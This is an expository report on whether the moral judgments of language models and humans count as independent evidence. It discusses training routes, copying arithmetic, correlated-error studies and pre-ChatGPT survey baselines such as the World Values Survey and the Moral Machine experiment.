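# Testing whether human and AI value judgments are independent

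## What would make a model's moral judgment independent of ours?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give the same answers to moral questions as people do. Whether this match is evidence that the shared answer is a good one depends on how it came about. A court learns more from two people who each saw an accident than from one who saw it and a friend who heard the story from him. Developers train language models on what people have written, so a model may, like the friend, be repeating what it got from others. People may also be picking up moral views from chatbots, now that these are widely used.

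Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will get his unfinished novel published. He dies, the novel turns out to be tedious, and nobody else knows about the promise. She thinks it would be wrong to break it. She describes the situation to a chatbot, which also says that breaking the promise would be wrong. What does the chatbot's answer add to her own judgment?

If a model condemns breaking a promise to a dying person, that may be very little evidence that its judgment is independent of ours, because anyone could have predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the question of why promises bind from Aristotle and Aquinas through Hume and Kant to Scanlon, and novels, sermons and advice columns must contain far more on the subject than philosophy does. *Promises to the Dead*, according to its abstract on PhilEvents, notes that lay people often think promises to the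 dying are especially binding. It then argues that none of the four main theories of what promisers owe to the people they promise supports a duty to keep a promise once that person is dead. The case is useful because a system that had merely absorbed common opinion would condemn the broken promise whether or not there was a good argument for condemning it.

Models and people agree on much more than promises. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios and put the same scenarios to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model matched the human majority on 88 or 89% of the scenarios, which is about the rate at which the human annotators agreed with one another.

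### How a language model comes by moral verdicts

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, developers gather a huge amount of text and have the model predict it piece by piece. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Each time it guesses what comes next in a passage, the training program compares the guess with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later guesses. Nobody has to label anything as right or wrong, but a passage in which someone confesses to breaking a promise usually continues in certain ways, and a model that predicts such passages well has learned a good deal about what people condemn. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic say they expect their model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role of human text in its training.

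After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into something like an assistant. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers. They then show it pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust it to make the preferred kind more likely. In one common version, people choose the preferred answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the first model. If raters like answers that take promises seriously, the finished chatbot will give more of them.

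Neither the ratings nor the example answers have to come from people. Bhatia and colleagues used several collections of example answers, one of which consists of real conversations between people and an earlier chatbot, so a model that imitates it is imitating another model. Developers also use AI feedback deliberately. In the method described by the trade publisher TDWI (2026), the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of written principles and revises it, and the revised answers become training data. A separate model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better.

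The developers write those principles, Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how models should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on the results.

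The constitution touches on the woman's problem. Askell and colleagues write that people sometimes keep a promise after circumstances have changed because they see a lasting value in being someone who keeps their word. They use this as an analogy for the few absolute limits on Claude's conduct and don't discuss deathbed promises. Still, a model trained on the constitution has been exposed to the verdict there as well as in its pretraining text. Several Claude models also wrote first-draft text for parts of the constitution, so it isn't entirely accurate to say that the developers wrote it.

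Pretraining and the later training on example answers both seem to matter. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found moral distinctions already present after pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues found that learning to imitate example answers largely settles which stances a model expresses.

### Four routes to the same verdict

The woman and the chatbot could have come to agree in any of four ways, or by several at once.

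1. Human writing enters the model. People condemned broken promises in print, the model learned to predict the print, and the chatbot's answer is a distant echo of it.
2. Raters and developers shape the model afterwards, through example answers, ratings and written principles. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weigh moral concerns in systematically different ways. That would make sense if each company's post-training left its own stamp, though the study could not establish where in training the differences arose.
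3. AI output shapes people, or answers in their place. The woman may owe her view to an earlier chat, or to an article that somebody drafted with a chatbot's help. In survey research there is a blunter version, in which a respondent pastes the questions into a chatbot and hands in its answers as their own. Askell and colleagues write of human thinking as coming to run more and more through conversations with AI. That is a developer's expectation and measures nothing, but it describes the route well.
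4. Both respond to something else. It might be the facts of the case, such as the comfort the friend took in the promise. It might be an argument, say that nobody could reassure the dying if such promises lapsed at death. Or it might be a disposition that all humans share, and that all human authors therefore share too.

These routes affect one another. A person who got a view from a chatbot may post it online, where it becomes part of the next model's pretraining text.

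Counting agreements does not show what produced them. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) illustrate this in *The problem of dependency* with two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. The doctors may have read the same test results, talked to each other, or had the same training, and any of these can produce the same correlation between their reports. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only when circumstances change. For instance, a laboratory error will mislead both doctors if they relied on one blood test, but doctors who ordered separate tests have some protection. Researchers therefore have to find or create a situation in which one of the explanations cannot apply.

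### When agreement adds evidence

Agreement between two judges is *corroboration* if it adds evidence because the second judge did not simply take the verdict from the first, or from a source both share. It is *shared-source agreement* if both judgments come from the same earlier material or influence. The philosopher Zach Barnett illustrates the difference in *Belief Dependence* with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good neighbours. Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna has the other. The majority would be a reason to side with Beth and Chad if they had worked separately, but the student recalls seeing Chad copy from Beth, so there is only one independent answer on each side.

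Of Barnett's characters, Dawn is more like a language model than Chad is, since a model has no single Beth. Dawn looks at the answers of three reliable friends, who worked separately, and adopts the most popular one. Nobody could predict her answer from any one friend's, and she may well be more reliable than any of them. Even so, someone who has already seen the friends' answers learns nothing from hers. A model that had distilled human opinion about promises would be in the same position. The woman, who has consulted only herself, might learn from it roughly what people who write about such things tend to think, but a researcher with a good survey of human opinion would learn nothing. So a model can be a very good guide to moral opinion without being a second source of evidence about the moral question itself.

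Judges who have had no contact with each other can still fail to be independent. Barnett gives the example of millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they may all have discovered separately. If nobody can misapply the method, they are bound to agree, and a million of their verdicts are no better evidence than one. *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* argues something similar about miracles, that many witnesses who never colluded can still lack the kind of independence needed for each report to add to the evidence.

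This is why only some forms of the fourth route give corroboration. Suppose the woman and the chatbot both respond to the facts. If each would have answered differently had the facts been different, their agreement is some evidence that she has weighed the case properly. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chatbot has only her description of the case. If she forgot to mention that her friend had released her from the promise, both will reach the wrong answer.

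Arguments are a harder case, because two judges who follow the same argument are using one method, like the people watching the chicken, but each also has a chance to notice that the argument is bad. Barnett considers a case in which Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it. His agreement is some evidence that the answer is right if he sometimes catches her mistakes, but not if he is known never to change an answer after checking, however carefully he appears to check. Similarly, if a model learned the argument about reassuring the dying from human authors, the value of its agreement depends on whether it would have rejected the argument had it been flawed.

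Shared dispositions don't corroborate a moral verdict if they would have produced it whether or not it was correct. Suppose evolution has left everyone ready to condemn promise-breakers, even when nothing supports the condemnation. Every author has this disposition, so any large body of human writing will reflect it, and a model that learns from the writing will acquire it. The woman and the chatbot then agree because of evolution that took place long before the writing or the chatbot existed. This is shared-source agreement with an unusually remote source, and it is hard to detect because researchers can't eliminate the disposition by removing a particular set of documents.

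None of this requires a view on whether there are moral truths. The "right answer" can be a truth about ethics, if there are any, or the verdict that people's various traditions would converge on after long reflection. Askell and colleagues leave both possibilities open. On either reading, the ideal is conditional independence, where once the right answer is fixed, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. Real judges fall short of this to varying degrees, so it is usually more useful to ask how much information a second verdict adds than whether the judges are independent.

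Occasional disagreement does not show that a judge is independent. In another of Barnett's variations, Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six. Otherwise he copies her. He disagrees with her a sixth of the time and is right more often than not, but his answers add no information to hers. The 11 or 12% of items on which chatbots disagreed with the human majority could be noise of this kind.

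Machidon and colleagues did find a difference in the reasons that people and models gave. In scenarios about duties and excuses, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, at 27% of their choices, while the models cited it much less and cited harm, disrespect and injustice more often. This difference doesn't show that the models reached their verdicts independently, because a model could copy a verdict from people and then generate different reasons for it. Machidon and colleagues themselves warn that the reasons a model gives need not be what produced its verdict.

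Asking a second chatbot doesn't help much either, because its judgments are probably far from independent of the first's. The three leading models in that study agreed with each other on 91% of verdicts. On everyday moral cases, the principles they cited overlapped far more than the human annotators' did (0.69 against 0.42, where 1 means identical choices).

### Four methods, and the routes they can test

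Researchers have four main ways of closing a route. They can compare a model's moral judgments with those people made before language models existed. They can also compare them with the judgments of people today who have had little *AI exposure*, meaning contact with AI-generated text or advice, either directly or through media, schools and other people. They can use *training-data attribution* to estimate which documents a model's output depends on. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), for example, found little word-for-word overlap between models' moral reasoning and training text, which suggests that the models generalise from many passages rather than recite one. Finally, they can try *data ablation*, which means retraining a model without a chosen part of its data to see what changes.

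| Method | Human writing shapes the model | Raters and developers shape the model | AI shapes people or answers for them | Something else lies behind both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data from before language models | no | no | yes | no |
| People with little AI exposure | no | no | yes | no |
| Training-data attribution | yes | yes | no | no |
| Data ablation | yes | yes | no | no |

The first two methods supply a *human baseline*, a set of human judgments to compare with the model's. They rule out only AI influence on the human judgments. If a survey from 1990 found that people condemned breaking promises to the dying, chatbots can't have influenced their answers, but a model may still have learned that view from people like them. An older opinion may even be more likely to have reached the model, since it has had longer to get into print.

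Attribution and ablation can help trace the source of the model's judgment, provided that researchers have access to the training data. If a model still condemned the broken promise after being retrained on data without any discussion of promises, it would not have needed those discussions to reach its verdict. That result would not show where the woman got hers. Anyone claiming that the two judgments are independent therefore needs at least one method from each pair.

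No entry in the last column is "yes". Researchers can only approach the fourth route by ruling out the other three, and even then they can't tell two judges who each weighed the facts from two who inherited the same bias.

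## How can dependence be measured when there is no answer key?

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the woman who promised to publish her dying friend's novel gets 80% of yes-or-no moral questions right, whether the right answer is yes or no. The chance that she calls breaking the promise wrong is 0.8 if it is wrong and 0.2 if it isn't. If she does call it wrong, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so someone who began at even odds should now think it 80% likely that breaking the promise is wrong.

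Suppose the chatbot is also right 80% of the time and agrees with her. If the two judgments are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the odds rise 16-fold and the observer's confidence rises from 50% to 94%.

Barnett requires the two judgments to be conditionally independent both given that the act is wrong and given that it isn't. If H is the human condemning the act, M is the model condemning it and W is the act being wrong, then P(M | H, W) = P(M | W) and P(M | H, not W) = P(M | not W). Hudson's *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (2026) traces the idea back to Keynes in 1921.

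The suppositions matter because reliable judges often agree whether or not they are independent. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time. The second opinion can still be worth having. In his example, it raises an observer's confidence from about 83% to about 96%, provided the two people are independent.

### What copying does to the odds

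Suppose instead that the chatbot repeats her verdict with probability c, and otherwise judges alone and is right 80% of the time, as before. When both condemn the act, the odds go up by a factor of

0.8 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.8] ÷ (0.2 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.2])

The factor is the probability that both condemn the act if it is wrong, divided by the probability that both condemn it if it is not. If the act is wrong, she condemns it with probability 0.8, and the chatbot then either copies her or reaches the same verdict by itself. The factor is 16 if the chatbot never copies her, 6 if it copies half the time, and about 4.3 if it copies nine times in ten. If it always copies, the factor is 4, the same as for her verdict alone.

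Most of the loss occurs at low rates of copying. Copying one verdict in ten already brings the factor below 12. Copying lowers the factor almost entirely by adding shared mistakes. Two independent judges of this quality both condemn an innocent act only 4% of the time. If one of them copies half of the other's verdicts, that figure triples to 12%, while the chance that both rightly condemn a wrong act rises only from 64% to 72%.

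The formula gives the same numbers whether the chatbot copies the woman, she copies the chatbot, or, with probability c, both take their verdict from a book that is itself right 80% of the time. It therefore covers both human writing shaping the model and AI shaping people, and c measures how much the two judges share, but not who got it from whom. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) similarly gives each copier a fixed probability of copying any particular value, and treats whatever the copier revises or adds as an independent contribution.

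An average value of c can mislead about a particular question, though. In one of Barnett's cases, Chad copies Beth's answer whenever she has noted that she is very sure of it, and otherwise works the problem out himself. His agreement is evidence only when he does the work himself. Similarly, a model might repeat the received view about deathbed promises, on which much has been written and most of it agrees, but come closer to judging alone on a dilemma that few people have written about. A c of 0.5 across all questions would then make its verdict on deathbed promises look more independent than it is.

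### One agreement rate, many explanations

It would be convenient if researchers could work out c from how often people and models agree. Suppose they put a long list of moral questions to both and the answers match 84% of the time. Two judges who never copy and who are each right just over 91% of the time would match that often. But so would two judges who are right 80% of the time, if one copied half of the other's verdicts. In the first case their joint verdict is worth a factor of about 108, and in the second it is worth 6. Other combinations fit equally well:

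| Each judge is right | Share of verdicts copied | Agreement | What a joint verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | none | 84% | 108 |
| 80% | 50% | 84% | 6 |
| 60% | 67% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 68% | 84% | 1 |

In the last row both judges are guessing, so their agreement is not evidence for either verdict. The first row also has a mirror image, in which two independent judges are each wrong 91% of the time and their agreement is strong evidence for the opposite verdict. The 88 or 89% agreement that Machidon and colleagues found between chatbots and human majorities has the same problem, because it fits both a factor above 200 and a factor of about 5.

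A bigger survey would estimate the 84% more precisely but would not resolve the ambiguity. Two judges answering yes-or-no questions can give four possible pairs of verdicts. The frequencies of these pairs add up to one, so the data supply only three independent numbers. Even without allowing for copying, there are five unknowns, which are each judge's error rate on acts that are wrong and on acts that aren't (four numbers) and the share of acts that are wrong. With three judges, the data supply seven numbers and there are seven unknowns. That is just enough to estimate the unknowns if the analyst assumes conditional independence, but it leaves no extra data to test that assumption.

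Medical statisticians often face this problem when they assess diagnostic tests for a disease and have no perfectly accurate test to compare them with. Their usual tool, latent class analysis, treats the patient's true condition as an unknown and infers it from the pattern of results. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that two tests that work on the same biological principle break the assumption of conditional independence. Adding a term for the dependence leaves more unknowns than the data can determine, so there is no unique estimate.

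Ignoring the dependence isn't safe either. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* and *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* both warn that it can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy. In the second row of the table, for example, an analyst who assumed independence would wrongly estimate the judges' accuracy at 91%.

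### What an answer key makes visible

When researchers know the right answers, they can compare the mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted only the questions that both of two models got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. They left out the rest because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. One of their datasets covered 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have picked the same one a third of the time. On average, the models did so 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

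Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so some of the gap between 33% and 60% may come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted, which can happen when some inputs are harder than others. This explanation makes little difference to someone deciding how much weight to give two judges' agreement, because the judges still make the same errors.

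Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't carry over to yes-or-no questions, because two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question have necessarily given the same answer. The alternative is to mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and correlate the marks. From the average correlation ρ among n judges, researchers can calculate an effective number of judges:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

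If the errors are uncorrelated, the result is n, and if they are identical, it is 1. Kohli (2026) applied this formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the main dataset, the correlation ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

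Kohli also checked whether difficult items could explain this, measuring difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. Difficult items explained 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on that dataset. Human panels did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges, but Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from a pool, not by following individual people.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got a similar result when models judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three of the most capable models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right over 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective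 number of judges summarises lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Together with Kim and colleagues' finding, these results suggest that models don't become more independent of one another as they improve.

The more relevant comparison for this report is between a person and a model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared the two on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and checking facts. Small committees of people and a Claude model were about equally accurate, and both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with about 13% if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a wider gap when people and models had to tell real images from synthetic ones. The correctness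 of one model's answers correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with that of another model's, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 with that of people's. On factual tasks, then, a model's judgment is partly independent of a person's, and it adds more independent evidence to a person's judgment than to another model's.

Human judgments may not stay separate from an AI's once people have seen its answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right on about 37% of the items that Claude got wrong, while people who saw three candidate answers from Claude were right on only about 21%. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, but the difference looks like AI influence on human judgment within a single session.

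### A test of transmission, with the answers in hand

Forecasting can be used to look for the same influence over years. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had three 2024 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's own figure is about 1.3).

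These correlations arise partly because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because neither could know the outcomes in advance. The correlations therefore reflect both what the models share and what no forecaster could have known. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters come from other research and may not be directly comparable.

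Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers (r = 0.20), but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and accurate model answers would lie in the same direction. Once Spiro controlled for movement towards the outcomes, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are much more accurate than those models were, so they had little reason to copy them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI shapes the views of people in general.

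Another comparison gives some evidence of influence in the other direction, from humans to models. The topics on which human forecasters most overestimated the chance of a "yes" before ChatGPT were largely the same ones on which the models later did (r = 0.87). Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text, but the comparison covers only five topics, and some topics may lead any forecaster, human or model, to overestimate.

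This study is useful for moral questions because it shows which step they don't allow. Spiro could separate moving towards the model from moving towards the truth only because the questions had been settled. If people's views on promises drifted towards a chatbot's over the next decade, a researcher would have no settled answer to compare them with.

### Why the substitutes fail for moral verdicts

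All of these measures require someone to mark each answer right or wrong. For the broken promise, nobody can do this without assuming the answer in dispute. Models' and people's ratings on moral surveys are often highly correlated, but these correlations don't solve this problem because they compare verdicts rather than errors.

Kohli used the majority answer of 100 annotators as the answer key for the meaning of sentences, which is reasonable because a sentence means more or less what competent readers take it to mean. Using the majority as the key for moral questions would give the wrong result. A model that copied the majority perfectly would have no errors and look like a flawless judge, while a person whose moral judgment was better than everyone else's, such as an early opponent of slavery, would look like a bad one. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation,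 and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) makes this objection to consensus methods for labelling images, which throw out the accurate annotator when all the others are inaccurate.

Using a model as the answer key fails in a similar way. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

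Some statistical methods also estimate which judges are reliable from the pattern of votes alone. Kohli tested one of the best known, the Dawid-Skene method, and on the main dataset it did slightly worse than simply counting votes (70.7% against 72.0%). Such methods can wrongly rate judges as reliable when those judges make the same mistakes.

Researchers can't assume that dependence measured on factual questions is the same for moral ones. The factual estimates run from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the task and the models, so there is no single figure to apply. Developers also deliberately shape how their models answer moral questions, using written principles and ratings, which gives the models' verdicts a common source that answers about chemistry may not have. Moral questions with uncontroversial answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, don't help either, because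 hardly anyone gets them wrong and there are almost no errors to compare.

For diagnostic tests, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption* recommends that analysts ideally decide which tests depend on each other before looking at the results, using what they know about how the tests work. They may know, for example, that two tests measure the same chemical in the blood. For moral verdicts, analysts would need to find out what text the model was trained on and what people had heard, which takes evidence from outside the verdicts.

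### What would the agreement be evidence of?

So far we have called a judge "right" 80% of the time without saying what makes a judgment right. If there are no moral truths, it isn't obvious that agreement can corroborate anything. Two people who both like coriander, for example, don't give each other evidence that it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of disagreement covers only questions that have a fact of the matter, or that the people involved can reasonably believe have one.

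If the target is what most people currently think, a survey can supply the answer key. But the woman with the manuscript wants to know whether to keep her promise, and she could accept that most people would say yes and still wonder whether she should.

A more demanding target is what people would endorse after reflecting on the relevant facts and their other commitments. By this standard, there can be moral errors even if there are no moral truths. If she condemns breaking the promise only because she wrongly believes that her friend's family is waiting for the book, and would change her mind if she learned otherwise, her verdict is a mistake by her own standards. Researchers could build a rough answer key by having people work through cases at length and recording which of their first verdicts they abandon. This would be slow and imperfect, since people also abandon views because they are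 tired or want to fit in, and chatbots would have to be kept out of the discussions. But to the extent that it worked, researchers could use the key to count errors for the measures above.

The choice of target also affects which shared influences count as biases. An evolved disposition to condemn promise-breakers may be a shared bias if moral truths hold whatever humans feel. But if the target is what people would endorse on reflection, and they would stand by the disposition after learning where it came from, it is part of what makes the verdict right. So the same two judges, with the same data, could count as dependent under the first target and fairly independent under the second. Anyone who reports a degree of dependence for moral judgments therefore needs to say first what the judgments are supposed to get right.

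### When convergence counts

Philosophers face a version of this problem when different ethical theories agree. Consequentialists, Kantians, contractualists, virtue ethicists and defenders of common-sense morality disagree about what makes acts right, but they seem to give the same practical advice in many situations. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026) ask why this agreement should make anyone more confident in the advice. They conclude that the significance of convergence is harder to account for than most people would probably think, even when they grant the non-sceptical assumptions common in moral epistemology.

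The history of the theories gives one reason for doubt. *Looking Back and Ahead* suggests that the rival traditions have come to agree more over decades of dispute because their defenders adapted them to meet each other's objections. Consequentialists, for example, have repeatedly revised their account of what is valuable. If theorists repair a theory whenever others find its implications absurd, its agreement with the others on the promise was predictable, and by Barnett's test predictable agreement adds little. Language models go through a similar process. If a chatbot advised people to break promises to the dying, its developer would probably train it not to.

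*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* applies the point to whole societies. Some moral realists argue that moral views have tended to converge over history because people have been discovering moral facts. The paper argues that views can also converge for reasons that have nothing to do with rational debate, so the tendency alone doesn't support realism. Realists would need a history of how the convergence came about.

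Hudson rejects the argument from conditional independence altogether. If it worked, he says, a scientist could rerun an experiment with some trivial change, count each rerun as an independent source and gain more support for the hypothesis with almost no effort. The problem seems to lie in treating the reruns as conditionally independent, not in the argument itself. A rerun with the same flaw in the apparatus is not conditionally independent of the first run, because if the first went wrong, the second probably will too. The same applies to asking a chatbot a question again with one word changed. But Hudson is right that people assume conditional independence far too easily, and that judges can be influenced by common causes unrelated to the truth. He discusses a proposal by Dietrich and Spiekermann to hold those common causes fixed as well as the right answer. They accept that, as a result,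 large groups will sometimes be less reliable than single individuals. If the same influence pushes everyone towards the wrong answer, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Evidence doesn't have to be independent to be useful. Even agreement from a chatbot that copies nine verdicts in ten raises the factor from 4 to 4.3. Barnett agrees that partly dependent agreement is usually stronger evidence than copied agreement and weaker than independent agreement, but he describes a case in which it is stronger than both. If two judges have complementary strengths, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent judges. A model with no personal stake in a promise might complement people in this way, but the positive error correlations on factual tasks suggest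 the opposite.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) works out when the reply holds. It treats the human judgment and the model's as two noisy measurements of the same quantity. If the decision maker knows how good both measurements are, the model's helps whenever it carries relevant information that the human's lacks, no matter how correlated their errors are. When the quality of the model's measurement is uncertain, a benefit is guaranteed only if the error the two share is smaller than the model's minimum connection with the truth multiplied by the fraction of the variation in the human's judgments that is noise. For a careful human that fraction might be a tenth, and then even a modest shared error removes the guarantee. On real forecasting and social science questions, Byun and Wilder found that human and model errors were positively correlated.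 Telling the model to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

In the copying example, suppose the chatbot still copies half of the woman's verdicts but is right only 40% of the time when it judges alone. The factor for their agreement is then 3.5, compared with 4 for her verdict alone, so the chatbot's agreement should make an observer slightly less confident. To know that the chatbot helps at all, the observer has to know that it does better than chance when it judges alone. Barnett says that a person's reliability about politics, philosophy and religion is difficult, if not impossible, to settle, and a chatbot's reliability about deathbed promises is no easier to settle.

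## Can moral data collected before language models serve as a clean baseline?

The date of a moral judgment is the simplest outside evidence of where it came from. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nobody who answered a survey in 2018 got their answers from it. Researchers have many survey answers from before the release, but they collected them for other purposes and often asked different questions from the ones people now ask chatbots.

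### What the older surveys asked

The widest collection comes from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which have repeated many of their questions since the early 1980s. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German archive GESIS, combines their data for the last completed round and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. In most countries, interviewers questioned people in person. In one set of questions, respondents rated from one to ten whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion, divorce and euthanasia can ever be justified.

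The General Social Survey has tracked opinion in the United States since 1972. Its topics include sexual behaviour, racial stereotypes, gay marriage and immigration (Harvard Magazine, *Mapping Cultural Change*, 2012). The polling company Gallup has run a narrower survey every May since 2001. Interviewers read out a list of behaviours, now 20, and ask whether each is "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether it should be legal (wording from Gallup's 2023 questionnaire). The samples are small, with 1,001 adults interviewed by telephone in 2026 (FOX 7 Austin, *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows*, 2026).

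Psychologists measure moral concerns with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has six questions on each of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of the 30 questions ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, and half ask whether the respondent agrees with a statement. In September 2021, the polling company Kantar gave the Norwegian version to a web panel and collected 1,282 usable responses. On a scale from 6 to 36, respondents averaged about 27 for care and fairness and between 20 and 22 for the rest. Nearly five years later, *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) used these responses as the human baseline for six language models.

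The biggest dataset came from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an online game in which a driverless car's brakes fail and the player chooses who dies. The accidents varied nine things, including the victims' number, age and sex and whether they were crossing legally. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. Players spared younger characters 49 percentage points more often than older ones, with a standard error of less than a tenth of a point. That estimate is precise for the people who chose to play, but they weren't selected to represent any population, and only 492,921 of them filled in the optional questions about their age, education, income and beliefs.

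### What an early date rules out

The copying formula could not tell who had copied whom. An old survey rules out copying from the chatbot and leaves the other routes open. (Developers may even have trained the model on the survey's published results, which is a separate problem.)

A fixed baseline also makes it easier to see when a model has changed. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared the preferences of 52 models on the driverless-car dilemmas with those of the original players. It scored each preference as the chance of sparing characters with some attribute minus the chance of sparing characters without it, so 0 means indifference. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 favoured people who were crossing legally, with a score of 0.7, but later versions scored close to 0. The human figures date from 2018 or earlier, so people's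 opinions can't have contributed to this change. If the researchers had surveyed people again for each version, they would also have had to check whether people's opinions had changed.

The same study shows how a model's scores can differ from people's without being independent of them. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 for saving the larger group, while the human players scored 0.6, which means they spared the larger group about 80% of the time. A model that gave the most popular human answer in every case, as Barnett's Dawn does when she adopts her friends' majority answer, would score 1. GPT-4's higher score therefore need not reflect a firmer conviction of its own.

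A clean human sample also doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each model's profile was from the Norwegian average, giving less weight to differences in directions where Norwegians themselves vary a lot. When they reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement instead of strong disagreement, Gemma 4's distance fell from 5.42 to 2.80, though the questions and the Norwegian sample were the same. Three of the six models failed a check for attention to the questions, and some of their flat, middling answers were close to human ones on average. We can't learn anything about morality from that kind of agreement, even if we are certain the humans had never seen a chatbot.

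### Where to put the cutoff

A cutoff earlier or later than November 2022 is also defensible. OpenAI gave developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in mid-2020, and some of its output reached the web, so a strict researcher might discard all data collected after that. A less strict one might accept later data, arguing that a chatbot can't change the results of a national survey until a large share of the country uses it. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2023 (little more than 1% of the world's population), over 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Andersen and Dichas cite an estimate that 53% of the general population took up generative AI within three years.

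Going by the fieldwork dates that GESIS lists, a strict cutoff at GPT-3's release would exclude 17 of the 102 national surveys in the joint values file, including those in Canada, Kenya, Morocco and Uruguay. Mongolia's survey was under way at the time. The cutoff would also exclude the Norwegian sample. Yet the influence it removes was probably tiny, because before ChatGPT very few people had discussed a moral question with a language model or knowingly read an opinion written by one.

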